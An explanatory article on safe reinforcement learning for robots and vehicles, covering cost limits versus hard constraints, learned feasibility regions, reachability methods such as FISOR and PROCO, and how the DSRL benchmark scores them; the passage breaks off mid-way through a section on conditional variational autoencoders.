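# Setting how cautious a safe reinforcement learning policy is: learned safety regions and hard constraints

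## What it means for a learned policy to be safe, and to be cautious

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and reward. At each step the machine is in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it learns to choose actions that bring in more reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each state is its policy, which is usually a neural network. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the policy to obey safety rules, such as keeping a minimum distance between a robot arm and a person. Researchers in the field mostly have robots, self-driving cars and industrial control systems in mind, where a violation can injure someone or wreck the equipment.

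Nearly all work on safe reinforcement learning starts from the same model of the problem, but researchers disagree on how strict the safety rules should be and where in the system to enforce them. Some want a policy that breaks no rule at any step, while others allow some violations and cap the total. Others use data to estimate a region of safe behaviour that the designer can enlarge or shrink, or leave the policy as it is and check each action just before the machine carries it out.

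### Reward, cost and the limit

That model is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory the mathematician Eitan Altman worked out in the 1990s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a second number for each step, the cost. The cost is zero while the policy keeps the rules and positive when it breaks one. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Adding up the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) gives the reward return R, and adding up the costs gives the cost return C. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the designer's problem in its usual form:

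$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected reward return among those whose expected cost return is at most d. The designer chooses d, the cost limit, which papers also write as κ, l or ξ. If a task assigns a cost of 1 to every step inside a forbidden zone, then d = 10 allows ten such steps per episode on average.

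A cost limit lets the designer specify how much violation is acceptable. The training procedure then finds how heavily to penalize violations, typically with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward and training as usual would be simpler, but the designer would have to guess how heavily to weigh violations against reward, and a bad guess yields a policy that is either reckless or too cautious to be useful.

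Many papers discount future costs by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that a violation t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as one now. Suppose a policy breaks a rule once every 20 steps through an episode of 1,000 steps. Its undiscounted cost return is 50, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost return is about 5. The policy would therefore meet a limit of 10 on the discounted return but far exceed the same limit on the undiscounted one. Limits from two papers can be compared only after checking which sum each one limits.

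### Soft and hard constraints

A limit on an expected total is a soft constraint. A hard constraint forbids every single violation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, set the two against each other with a violation function h, which is zero or negative in a state that keeps the rules and positive in a state that breaks one. The cost is then the positive part of h:

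$$\text{soft:}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le d \qquad\qquad \text{hard:}\ \ h(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

The soft version constrains an expectation, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small violations from rare large ones. Suppose d = 10 and there is no discount. A policy that spends ten steps in the forbidden zone in every episode meets the limit exactly, and so does one that spends a hundred steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the others. An engineer might find only one of these tolerable, and which one depends on whether the zone is a lawn or a cliff edge. Zheng and colleagues object to soft constraints because any positive limit leaves some chance of a violation, which they consider unacceptable in safety-critical industry.

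*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations, ranging from a limit on the expected total cost to a limit that holds at every step with probability 1. One of them caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. This is hard to optimize directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is always at least as large as that probability. A limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have no unsafe steps, while a limit of 10 does not guarantee that any will.

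In theory, a hard constraint is a soft one with d = 0, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, the policy has to rely on a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward, future cost or the worst future violation, and a critic's estimate of future cost is almost never exactly zero. Zheng and colleagues point out that requiring this estimate to be zero rules out nearly every policy, including good ones. They instead have the critic predict the worst future violation, which can be well below zero.

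### Safe now, and safe from here on

A state can satisfy a safety rule even when no policy can avoid breaking that rule later. For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 / 10 = 40 m. If the car is 30 m from the obstacle, it still satisfies the rule "do not collide", but no policy can prevent the collision. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

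The car is inside the safe set, which contains every state that violates no rule at that moment (h(s) ≤ 0). It is outside the feasible region, which contains every state from which at least one policy can avoid violations forever (h(s_t) ≤ 0 at all later steps). At 20 m/s, the safe set extends to the obstacle's bumper, but the feasible region ends 40 m before it.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, draw the same distinction and add that each policy has its own feasible set. A policy that never brakes will hit the obstacle from any distance, so its set contains no states in which the car is moving. A policy that brakes gently has a larger set. A policy that brakes early enough and as hard as the car allows has the largest set, which is the feasible region.

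Now suppose the designer plans for braking at only 4 m/s². The required distance becomes 400 / 8 = 50 m. A car at 45 m could still stop, but the designer has ruled out that position. The extra 10 m are a margin the designer chose. This margin grows with speed. At 30 m/s, the two distances are 90 m and 112.5 m.

The margin protects against errors in the policy's estimates. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a policy that plans for 5 m/s² starts braking 40 m from the obstacle and reaches it at about 9 m/s. A learned policy is always exposed to such errors because it has no stopping-distance formula and must estimate the boundary from experience. Hao and colleagues had a policy learn the boundary in a simulated braking task, with distance and speed as the state. The learned boundary followed the true one closely over most of the range, with larger errors in states that training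 had seldom visited. Errors there are hard to catch because the designer has little to check the estimate against.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "conservative" to mean at least three different things. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, praise the safety-first half of their own method as "conservatively safe" but criticize the policies of Zheng and colleagues as "excessively conservative".

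The simplest form of caution is a **low cost limit**. Lowering the limit d from 40 to 10 allows only a quarter as many violations, without specifying how the policy should reduce them.

A **small permitted region** restricts states or actions directly, as the 50 m rule does. In the method of Koirala and colleagues, the policy picks a short numerical code, and a network trained on low-cost behaviour translates the code into an action. The designer confines the code to a range from −ε to ε. Shrinking ε leaves fewer actions available, all of them close to what the network has learned as typical safe behaviour. This setting does not include a cost limit, so the number of violations at a given ε is unknown until someone measures it.

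**Pessimistic predictions** build caution into the critics' estimates. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains two critics for danger and uses the higher estimate, and trains two for reward and uses the lower one. CPQ, an older method, also makes its cost critic pessimistic, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains, and trains its reward critic only on steps that look safe.

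Choosing a smaller safety region can be hard to distinguish from making a pessimistic prediction. An engineer who knows the brakes can manage 5 m/s² but plans for 4 has chosen a smaller region. If she doesn't know what the brakes can manage and guesses 4 to be careful, she has made a pessimistic prediction. The planned stopping distance is 50 m in both cases, but more data should improve the guess and shrink its margin, while the chosen margin should stay the same.

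Pessimism in the critics doesn't reliably produce a cautious policy either. Liu and colleagues found that CPQ far exceeded the cost limit on some robot navigation tasks, but was so cautious on driving tasks that it earned almost no reward. They attribute this inconsistency to the difficulty of estimating future cost, since the policy takes risks when the estimate is too low and becomes overly cautious when it is too high.

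So it is better to distinguish the setting from its effect. Conservativeness, as an effect, is how much reward a policy gives up to avoid violations. This can be measured in Hao and colleagues' braking task because the best solution is known. Their method and an older one, Constrained Policy Optimization, both stopped the car in time from all 15 starting positions. On a score that penalizes hard braking, jerky braking and speed, their method was on average 1% worse than the best possible, while the older method was 39% worse. Some of that 39% may come from poor optimization rather than caution, and the same uncertainty applies to most comparisons in which a safe policy earns little reward.

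### Learning from recorded data

A policy that learns by trial and error will break some rules along the way, which matters for a real car but not for a simulated robot. Much of the recent work therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data with no new trials. Only the finished policy has to be safe, because training involves no contact with the environment and so cannot hurt anyone, as Wachi and colleagues note.

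The drawback of training offline is that the policy's mistakes are never tested. A critic learns by comparing its prediction for a state and action with the reward that followed plus its own prediction for the next state, assuming the best available action there. Finding that action means searching over all possible actions, including out-of-distribution actions, which nobody in the data ever took. The critic's predictions for these actions are extrapolations. Some are much too high, and the search for the maximum selects those. The inflated value then feeds into the prediction for the previous state, and so on backwards. A system that could run trials would try the action, get less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but offline training has no way to do this.

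When a critic predicts danger, the same error makes actions seem too safe. Training uses the lowest danger the critic predicts for any action, and Zheng and colleagues warn that out-of-distribution actions lead to severe underestimates. Suppose the recorded drivers always braked in a straight line. The critic might then rate swerving onto the verge at 20 m/s as perfectly safe, since the records contain no swerves to correct that estimate.

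The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, often with an explicit limit on how far the two may diverge. An offline method therefore has to balance reward, cost and closeness to the data. Staying close to the data can reduce reward for reasons that have little to do with safety. If none of the recorded drivers drove well, a policy that stays close to their behaviour will not drive well either. Two techniques for staying close recur throughout this literature, one for training critics and one for training policies.

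**Expectile regression** estimates what the best recorded action is worth without asking the critic about unrecorded ones. Let Q(s,a) be the predicted value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) a single value for the state. Ordinary least squares would make V(s) the average of Q over the recorded actions. Expectile regression makes the squared error lopsided:

$$L_\omega(u) = \big|\,\omega - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\,\big|\; u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s), \quad 0.5 < \omega < 1$$

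The term in bold is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With ω = 0.9, an action worth more than V(s) gets weight 0.9 and an action worth less gets weight 0.1. If the data contain two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the fitted value is 9, compared with an average of 5. With ω = 0.99 it is 9.9. As ω approaches 1, the fitted value approaches that of the best recorded action, and the critic never has to evaluate actions outside the data.

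The danger estimate should reflect the least dangerous recorded action, so Zheng and colleagues reverse the weights. As a result, ω also affects how cautious the policy is. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, with predicted worst violations of −1 (no violation ever) and 4 (a severe violation). With ω = 0.9, the reversed fit gives −0.5, and the method counts the state as feasible because the value is below zero. With ω = 0.7, the fit gives +0.5, and the state counts as infeasible. When Zheng and colleagues varied ω on a simulated task, lower values made the policy more conservative. Having the policy propose more candidate actions and keeping the least dangerous one had the same effect.

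**Advantage-weighted regression** trains the policy itself, by imitation with favourites. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) says how much better an action is than the critic expects in that state. Writing 𝒟 for the recorded data, the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/T\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Without the exponential factor, the policy would simply copy the data. The factor gives good actions much more weight than bad ones, and the temperature T sets how much more. At T = 1, an action with advantage 2 gets a weight of 7.4 and one with advantage −2 gets 0.14. Koirala and colleagues apply the same method to safety by flipping the sign, so that actions with lower predicted cost than usual get more weight. In both cases, the policy imitates only actions recorded in the data.

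The exponential is also the weak point because it magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic overrates an action by 3 at T = 1, the action's weight becomes about twenty times too large, and a few such mistakes can dominate training. Programmers cap the weights to limit this, but then all actions at the cap count equally, even if the critic ranks them differently. Keswani and colleagues instead nudge the policy in the direction that improves the critic's prediction, while keeping it near the recorded action. On two simulated tasks, with a walking robot and a drone, their method stayed under the cost limit throughout training, while a version that used advantage-weighted regression exceeded it several times. Two tasks are not many, but the result is unsurprising given how the exponential magnifies errors.

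### How the common benchmark keeps score

Most offline methods report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It covers 38 simulated tasks. In the 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, robots run or navigate around hazards. The 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym are similar but have shorter episodes, and the other 9 come from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues recorded more than 75,000 episodes by running existing safe-learning algorithms under a range of cost limits, so each dataset mixes careful and reckless behaviour.

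A policy gets two scores per task:

$$\text{normalized reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{normalized cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{d}$$

Here R_π and C_π are the policy's average undiscounted reward return and cost return in test episodes, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest reward returns on record for the task. A policy with a normalized cost above 1 counts as unsafe, and by convention a high reward does not make up for that. Normalized rewards can fall below 0 or slightly above 1. Because the records include unsafe episodes, a policy that keeps to the cost limit may not be able to reach a normalized reward of 1.

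The cost score depends heavily on d, and papers use different values of d. Liu and colleagues average each method's results over three limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues use a single, stricter limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, and Keswani and colleagues follow them. For example, a driving policy whose cost return is 15 regardless of the limit scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under Liu and colleagues' scheme. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%. Under the stricter scheme, the same policy scores 3 and counts as unsafe.

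Whatever the limit, the benchmark measures average cost over episodes. It therefore evaluates every method as if the goal were a soft constraint, even methods built to satisfy a hard one, as Keswani and colleagues note of their own results. Even a cost of 0.00 doesn't show that a method never violates the constraint. Keswani and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, test 20 episodes for each of three training runs. A method whose policies break a rule in one episode out of a hundred would complete all 60 episodes without a violation more than half the time.

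## The case for hard constraints: no violation at any step

The argument for hard constraints starts with irreversible accidents. A cost limit of 1 on collisions with pedestrians allows an average of one collision per episode, and a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one per hundred episodes. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected total cost spreads the danger of a single moment over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, and its average distance can be safe even if it hits someone.

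The same researchers also doubt that a cost limit works well in practice. Yu and colleagues complain that a suitable limit varies from task to task and depends on the engineer's intuition. Hao and colleagues note that as a tighter limit makes violations rare, the safety signal becomes sparse and the critic has little left to learn from. Zheng and colleagues tried three limits on three simulated tasks and found that most soft-constraint methods were highly sensitive to the choice. In some cases, a lower limit led to a higher final cost.

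The alternative is to consider only the worst violation in a trajectory instead of adding up all of them. If the constraint holds at the worst moment, it holds throughout.

### The worst future violation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a technique from control theory for finding the feasible region. It uses the violation function h, which is positive in states that break a rule, and gives each state the value

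$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

For a given policy, the maximum is the largest constraint value along the trajectory from s. The minimum is the lowest such maximum across all policies. If it is at most 0, at least one policy satisfies every constraint at every step from s onward, so s is feasible.

For the braking car from the previous section, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle in metres. At 20 m/s and 60 m away, full braking stops the car with 20 m to spare, so the value is −20. At 30 m away, the car would need another 10 m, so the value is +10. The value therefore measures the size of the margin or shortfall, whereas the lowest achievable cost is zero at both 41 m and 400 m.

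The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst that follows the best available action. Writing s′ for the next state, this gives a recursion:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\big\}$$

A critic can therefore learn the value one step at a time, much as it learns future reward.

Control engineers started with the states that violate a constraint and worked backwards to find every state from which the system cannot avoid reaching them. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) equates this backward reachable set with the infeasible region, so the feasible region is every other state. Finding it exactly requires solving a partial differential equation, which rarely has a closed-form solution. Numerical solutions on a grid work for small systems, but at 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require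 a trillion.

In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) added a discount factor, which made the solution unique and let repeated updates converge to it. Reinforcement learning could then be used to estimate the region instead, without a written model of the system's dynamics. However, the first methods of this kind learned only the safest possible policy, which gives a car no reason to drive to its destination.

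### Adding reward

Yu and colleagues combined the two aims in 2022. Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, maximizes reward from starting states inside the feasible region while keeping the worst future violation at or below zero. From starting states outside the region, it only minimizes the worst violation. The split is necessary because a violation is certain outside the region, so requiring zero violations from every starting state would leave the problem with no solution.

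To enforce the condition, the method learns a separate penalty weight for each state, whereas soft-constraint methods usually have one weight for the whole task. In infeasible states the condition can never hold, so the weight rises to a preset maximum and the safety penalty outweighs the reward.

The first test used a small system with a known numerical solution, an object that accelerates by at most 0.5 in either direction and has to keep its position and speed within ±5. The learned region closely matched that solution. In a harder test, a simulated drone had to track a circle while staying between two altitudes that were too close together for the circle to fit. The reachability policy followed the circle as far as the limits allowed, with no violations. A policy built on a control barrier function, a safety formula that engineers partly design by hand, also had no violations, but it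 flew only horizontally because its formula classed every state with upward or downward motion as unsafe.

The drone result is the best evidence that a policy can allow no violations without being overly cautious. Both policies had zero violations, and they performed differently because they recognized different amounts of the feasible region. This is why research on hard constraints puts so much effort into finding the largest feasible region, a task that *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies as the main difficulty.

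The method has limits that matter for real machines. Yu and colleagues prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy, but the proof assumes finitely many states and actions. The policy also learns where the safety boundary is by crossing it, so it violates the constraints more often early in training than more cautious methods do. On a real car, those early violations are what the designer wanted to prevent.

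### FISOR: the same idea with recorded data

Zheng and colleagues avoid violations in training by learning from recorded data. Their method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), keeps the split objective but trains the parts separately. In the 2022 method, the policy, the critics and the penalty weights all change together, so an error in one disrupts the others. When Zheng and colleagues adapted that method to recorded data, its average normalized reward was slightly below zero on all three groups of benchmark tasks, and on one group its average cost was 17 times the limit. Their adaptation may understate how well the 2022 method can perform, since it competes with their own, but they report tuning it carefully.

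FISOR begins by training a feasibility critic, whose update rule is the feasible Bellman operator:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\big\}$$

This is the recursion above with a discount γ just below 1. Without the discount, the critic could settle on wrong values. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, and the critic wrongly gives every state the value 25. The undiscounted rule leaves these values unchanged, since the larger of h(s) and 25 is always 25. With γ = 0.99, the rule changes the value of a safe state to 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 = 24.74, then lowers it again at the next update. If no violation lies ahead, the value ends up at −1.

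The rule also needs V_h(s′), the danger of the next state under the safest action. FISOR estimates it with the reversed expectile regression from the previous section. It trains a separate reward critic by ordinary expectile regression, without accounting for safety.

The policy then imitates the recorded actions, each with a weight w that depends on where the state lies:

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\!\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big)\ \text{if } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{when } V_h(s) \le 0 \\[4pt] \exp\!\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{when } V_h(s) > 0 \end{cases}$$

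Here A_r is the reward advantage, and A_h = Q_h − V_h measures how much an action's danger exceeds the estimated minimum for that state. In a feasible state, the policy favours rewarding actions but gives no weight to any action that leaves the feasible region. Checking one action at a time is enough in principle, because if the action leads to another feasible state, a safe action exists there too, and so on for the rest of the episode. In an infeasible state, the policy ignores reward and favours the least dangerous actions.

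The rule for infeasible states trains the policy to recover, even though a violation is already unavoidable there. When Zheng and colleagues removed the rule on six tasks with a simulated car, the average normalized cost rose from 0.53 to 4.09. A policy that has never learned to leave a hazard stays in it and keeps incurring cost.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict the noise. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in five steps. Zheng and colleagues prove that multiplying each example's training error by w makes the network produce actions in the weighted proportions, without an extra network to steer it. A diffusion model has an advantage over a simpler policy when the data contain several good responses.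 If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a bell-shaped distribution fitted to their steering would centre on the obstacle, whereas a diffusion model can represent left and right separately. Replacing FISOR's diffusion model with a bell-shaped policy raised the average cost on the same six tasks to 2.27.

Later work builds on this formulation. Keswani and colleagues use the same feasibility value and split objective offline, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses them to train diffusion policies through live trials. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to handle a budget for total cost.

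### Why not use the cost critic?

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a designer could keep the usual cost critic and call a state feasible when its predicted future cost is nearly zero. They used a toy task in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding two hazards. They computed the true feasible region by checking whether the agent could avoid a collision by braking and turning as hard as possible. They trained a cost critic and a feasibility critic on 100,000 recorded steps, half from a trained policy and half from a random one. The region where the feasibility critic was at most 0 resembled the true one, but the region where the cost critic was at most 0.001 was much too small.

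The cost critic fails here because its estimates are almost never exactly zero. An error of +0.002 can make any feasible state look infeasible, whereas the same error changes the feasibility critic's classification only near the boundary.

On eight benchmark tasks, replacing FISOR's feasibility critic with a cost critic lowered the average normalized reward from 0.39 to −0.03. It also made the policy less safe, raising the average normalized cost from 0.10 to 1.12. This is decent evidence for the feasibility critic, which also has a threshold, though loosening the cost critic's threshold of 0.001 might have closed some of the gap.

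### The settings of caution inside a hard-constraint method

FISOR has no cost limit, which its paper presents as an advantage, but it has several other parameters that make the policy more or less cautious. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its update rule and published settings.

The benchmark records whether a step had a cost, not how far the agent was from danger. Zheng and colleagues therefore set h to −1 in safe states and to a constant M in unsafe ones, with M = 25 in the main experiments. The discount factor was 0.99. A state that violates a rule then has the value 25. A safe state from which a violation is unavoidable at the next step has the value 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 = 24.74, and one step earlier the value is 24.48. For an unavoidable violation k steps ahead, the value is

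$$V_h = 26\,\gamma^k - 1$$

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form, for any two values of h, as a lower bound for infeasible states. The value should be positive for every k, because the violation is certain. With γ = 0.99, it is positive only up to k = 324. Beyond that, the critic classifies an infeasible state as feasible, even after perfect training. The value turns negative at 69 steps with M = 1, which Zheng and colleagues used in a separate set of imitation experiments, and at 64 steps with M = 25 and γ = 0.95.

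For many machines this hardly matters. The car at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop, which is 40 steps at ten steps a second. But if a boiler's controller acts once a second and the boiler overheats ten minutes after a bad setting, the violation is 600 steps away, and a FISOR critic with the published settings would classify the state as safe.

In the formula, requiring 26γ^k − 1 to be at most 0 is the same as requiring γ^k to be at most 1/26, or about 0.038. If a violation costs 1, γ^k is the discounted cost of a single violation k steps ahead. So when h takes only two values, the "hard" test is a cutoff on discounted cost, and M sets the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.001 would cover violations up to 687 steps ahead but leave far less room for the critic's errors. The feasibility critic has a real advantage over a cost critic only when h is graded, such as a distance, which the toy task had and the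 benchmark lacks.

A large M can also make the expectile regression classify feasible states as infeasible. Suppose some of the recorded actions in a state are safe, with value −1, and the rest lead to an unavoidable violation at the next step, with value about 24.7. The state is feasible because it has a safe action. But reversed expectile regression only approximates the minimum, and a large M raises the estimate. With M = 25 and FISOR's expectile setting ω = 0.9, the estimate turns positive once about 27% of the recorded actions are bad. That threshold rises to about 90% with M = 1 and ω = 0.9, or to about 43% with M = 25 and ω = 0.95. Once the critic classifies a state as infeasible, it also rules out the actions that lead there, which shrinks the estimated region further.

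A larger M makes the policy more cautious because the critic accounts for violations further in the future and more readily classifies states as unsafe if the recorded drivers often made mistakes there. Zheng and colleagues chose M = 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted value was around 0. Choosing M this way requires no trials, but the right M then depends on how reckless the recorded behaviour was.

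The temperatures α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 multiply the advantage, so higher values make the policy favour the better actions more strongly. In infeasible states, FISOR weights an action by exp(5x), where x is how far the critic's estimate of its danger falls below V_h, and caps the weight at 150. The weight reaches that cap at about x = 1, so all actions at least one unit less dangerous than V_h get the same weight, even though the danger scale runs from −1 to 25. FISOR partly compensates for this at run time by choosing the least dangerous of 16 candidate actions.

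Zheng and colleagues found that one group of settings worked on all 26 tasks they tried, whereas a cost limit often needs tuning for each task. Changing the expectile or the number of candidates also had little effect on whether the policy stayed safe. This is a practical advantage, but a designer who adopts a hard constraint still chooses a level of caution, and does so through settings that are harder to interpret than a cost limit. For example, a safety inspector would understand "at most ten violations per episode" but not "M = 25".

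### What a learned region can guarantee

A learned safety region is an estimate, so it can't strictly guarantee that a policy will never violate a constraint. Zheng and colleagues say that FISOR guarantees safety on every task, but by safety they mean a normalized cost below 1, and its policies still committed violations in 19 of the 26 tasks. They acknowledge this and give two reasons. The policy learns to avoid dangerous actions only in states that the training data cover, and a small mistake can carry it into other states. The critic's values are also only near-optimal, even within the data.

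Randomness can make a hard constraint impossible to satisfy. Yu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can rule out a violation and the feasible region is empty. The designer then has to assume a maximum gust strength or accept a small probability of violation, which makes the constraint soft again. Zheng and colleagues say FISOR may handle disturbances and probabilistic constraints badly.

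Defenders of hard constraints can answer that every learned policy has these errors, and that a policy aimed at zero violations should end up closer to zero than one aimed at ten. Hao and colleagues' results on four simulated robot tasks provide some support. Their feasibility-based method had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%, while Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost, ranged from 4.8% to 50%. A tighter cost limit might have narrowed the gap. Learning a feasible region also doesn't guarantee a low violation rate. Feasible region iteration, an earlier method that learns one, had a rate of 84% on the racing car task.

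The designer can also choose to make the learned region err on the small side, for instance by lowering the expectile. Zheng and colleagues consider a region that is too small acceptable because it still tends to give safe policies, although those policies earn less reward.

A true guarantee would need a proof about the trained network. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some range. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on building formally verified neural networks for the reachability value. Such a proof would cover the dynamics the engineer wrote down, so it would be only as reliable as that description. Without a proof, "hard constraint" describes the goal of training, and engineers have to measure the violation rate by testing.

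### When the data contain few violations

Learning a hard constraint offline requires data that contain violations. FISOR's critic learns which states are unsafe from recorded steps with h = 25. If there are none, it gives every state the value −1, so every state counts as feasible and the policy pursues reward alone. But few violations would be recorded in the applications with the strongest case for a hard constraint. An operator who sees a robot about to hit something presses the stop button, and the recording ends before any violation, in a state from which the robot could no longer avoid one.

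Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 benchmark tasks and trained FISOR on the rest. Its average normalized cost was 10.70, more than ten times the limit, and it was unsafe on every task. When they restored a tenth of the unsafe data, the average fell only to about 7.

PROCO generates the violations missing from the recorded data. It trains several networks on that data to predict the next state from the current state and action. A large language model then turns a plain-language description of the safety rule and the sensor readings into a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. PROCO predicts one step ahead from many recorded states, adding some noise to the action, and keeps the predictions that the program labels unsafe. The feasibility critic trains on these predicted violations and the recorded data, while the policy and the reward critic train only on the recorded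 data.

Under the instructions, the program should be somewhat stricter than the real rule, because predictions get worse with every step and a violation many steps ahead is hard to foresee reliably. Enlarging the unsafe zone brings the violation closer to the states that lead to it, which means a smaller k and a higher danger value in the formula above.

PROCO tests each program on 100 real unsafe examples and on the safe data. The program should flag all of the unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. In one task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 m from hazards and not to touch the pillars. The first program flagged 2% of the safe data, so PROCO replaced it with a stricter one. The second widened the zones to 0.60 m around hazards and 0.75 m around pillars, and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 m for hazards and 0.60 m for pillars, and was acceptable.

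With PROCO, FISOR's average cost on the safe-only data fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and it met the cost limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. Its average normalized reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. That is low, although the earlier reward is not a fair target because the policy earned it by violating the constraints.

The range of 10% to 30% also sets how cautious the policy is, and the choice is fairly arbitrary. When Xue and colleagues ran PROCO without the instruction to be stricter than the rule, the average cost was 1.51 and the average reward was 0.17. On these averages, the extra margin cut violations by more than half and lowered the reward by only 0.03. Most of the loss in reward came from giving the critic any information about danger at all. With all the original unsafe data restored, PROCO was less necessary to FISOR, and adding it improved safety but reduced reward.

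## The case for a learned safety region with an adjustable boundary

Researchers who favour an adjustable safety region argue that strict methods give up more reward than safety requires. Koirala and colleagues say that a constraint that is too tight rules out rewarding actions that would have been safe, while one that is too loose admits out-of-distribution actions, whose consequences the data can't predict. They consider FISOR too tight and say their own method has the advantage of letting the designer tighten or loosen the constraint. *LexiSafe* (2026), which introduces a competing offline method, also describes FISOR's policies as often overly conservative.

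*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers methods from control engineering that use mathematical functions to keep a machine inside a safe set. These methods also often explore too cautiously and end up with suboptimal policies. Most of the proposed remedies add a parameter that enlarges or shrinks the permitted set, but finding formal bounds on how far a designer can safely enlarge it remains an open problem.

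LSPC (latent safety-prioritized constraints), by Koirala and colleagues, applies this idea to recorded data. For each state, it learns a set of actions that resemble the low-cost ones in the data, whereas FISOR learns which states are feasible. A parameter ε sets how large the set of actions is. LSPC only loosely fits the hard-constraint label that Xue and colleagues give both methods. It trains without a cost limit, but it relies on an ordinary cost critic and never tests whether a state is feasible.

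### Conditional variational autoencoders

LSPC represents its region with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). An autoencoder has two neural networks. The encoder turns an input, which in LSPC is a recorded action, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. The latent space is the space of possible codes.

An ordinary autoencoder is a poor source of new actions, because a code picked at random may fall in a gap between the codes that occurred in training. A variational autoencoder closes these gaps. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and training draws the number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. A penalty pulls each distribution towards the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, a code drawn from the standard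 normal distribution usually decodes to something that resembles the data.

"Conditional" means the networks also receive some context, which for a policy is the state. *An Uncertain Future* (2016) used a CVAE to predict how things in a still photograph would move. In training, the encoder received the photograph and the true motion. At test time, the decoder received only the photograph and a random code, and different codes produced different plausible motions. A driving policy can work the same way. If there is an obstacle ahead, one code might decode to hard braking and another to gentle braking.

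Writing z for the code, q for the encoder and p for the decoder, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid s,a)}\big[\log p(a\mid s,z)\big]\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

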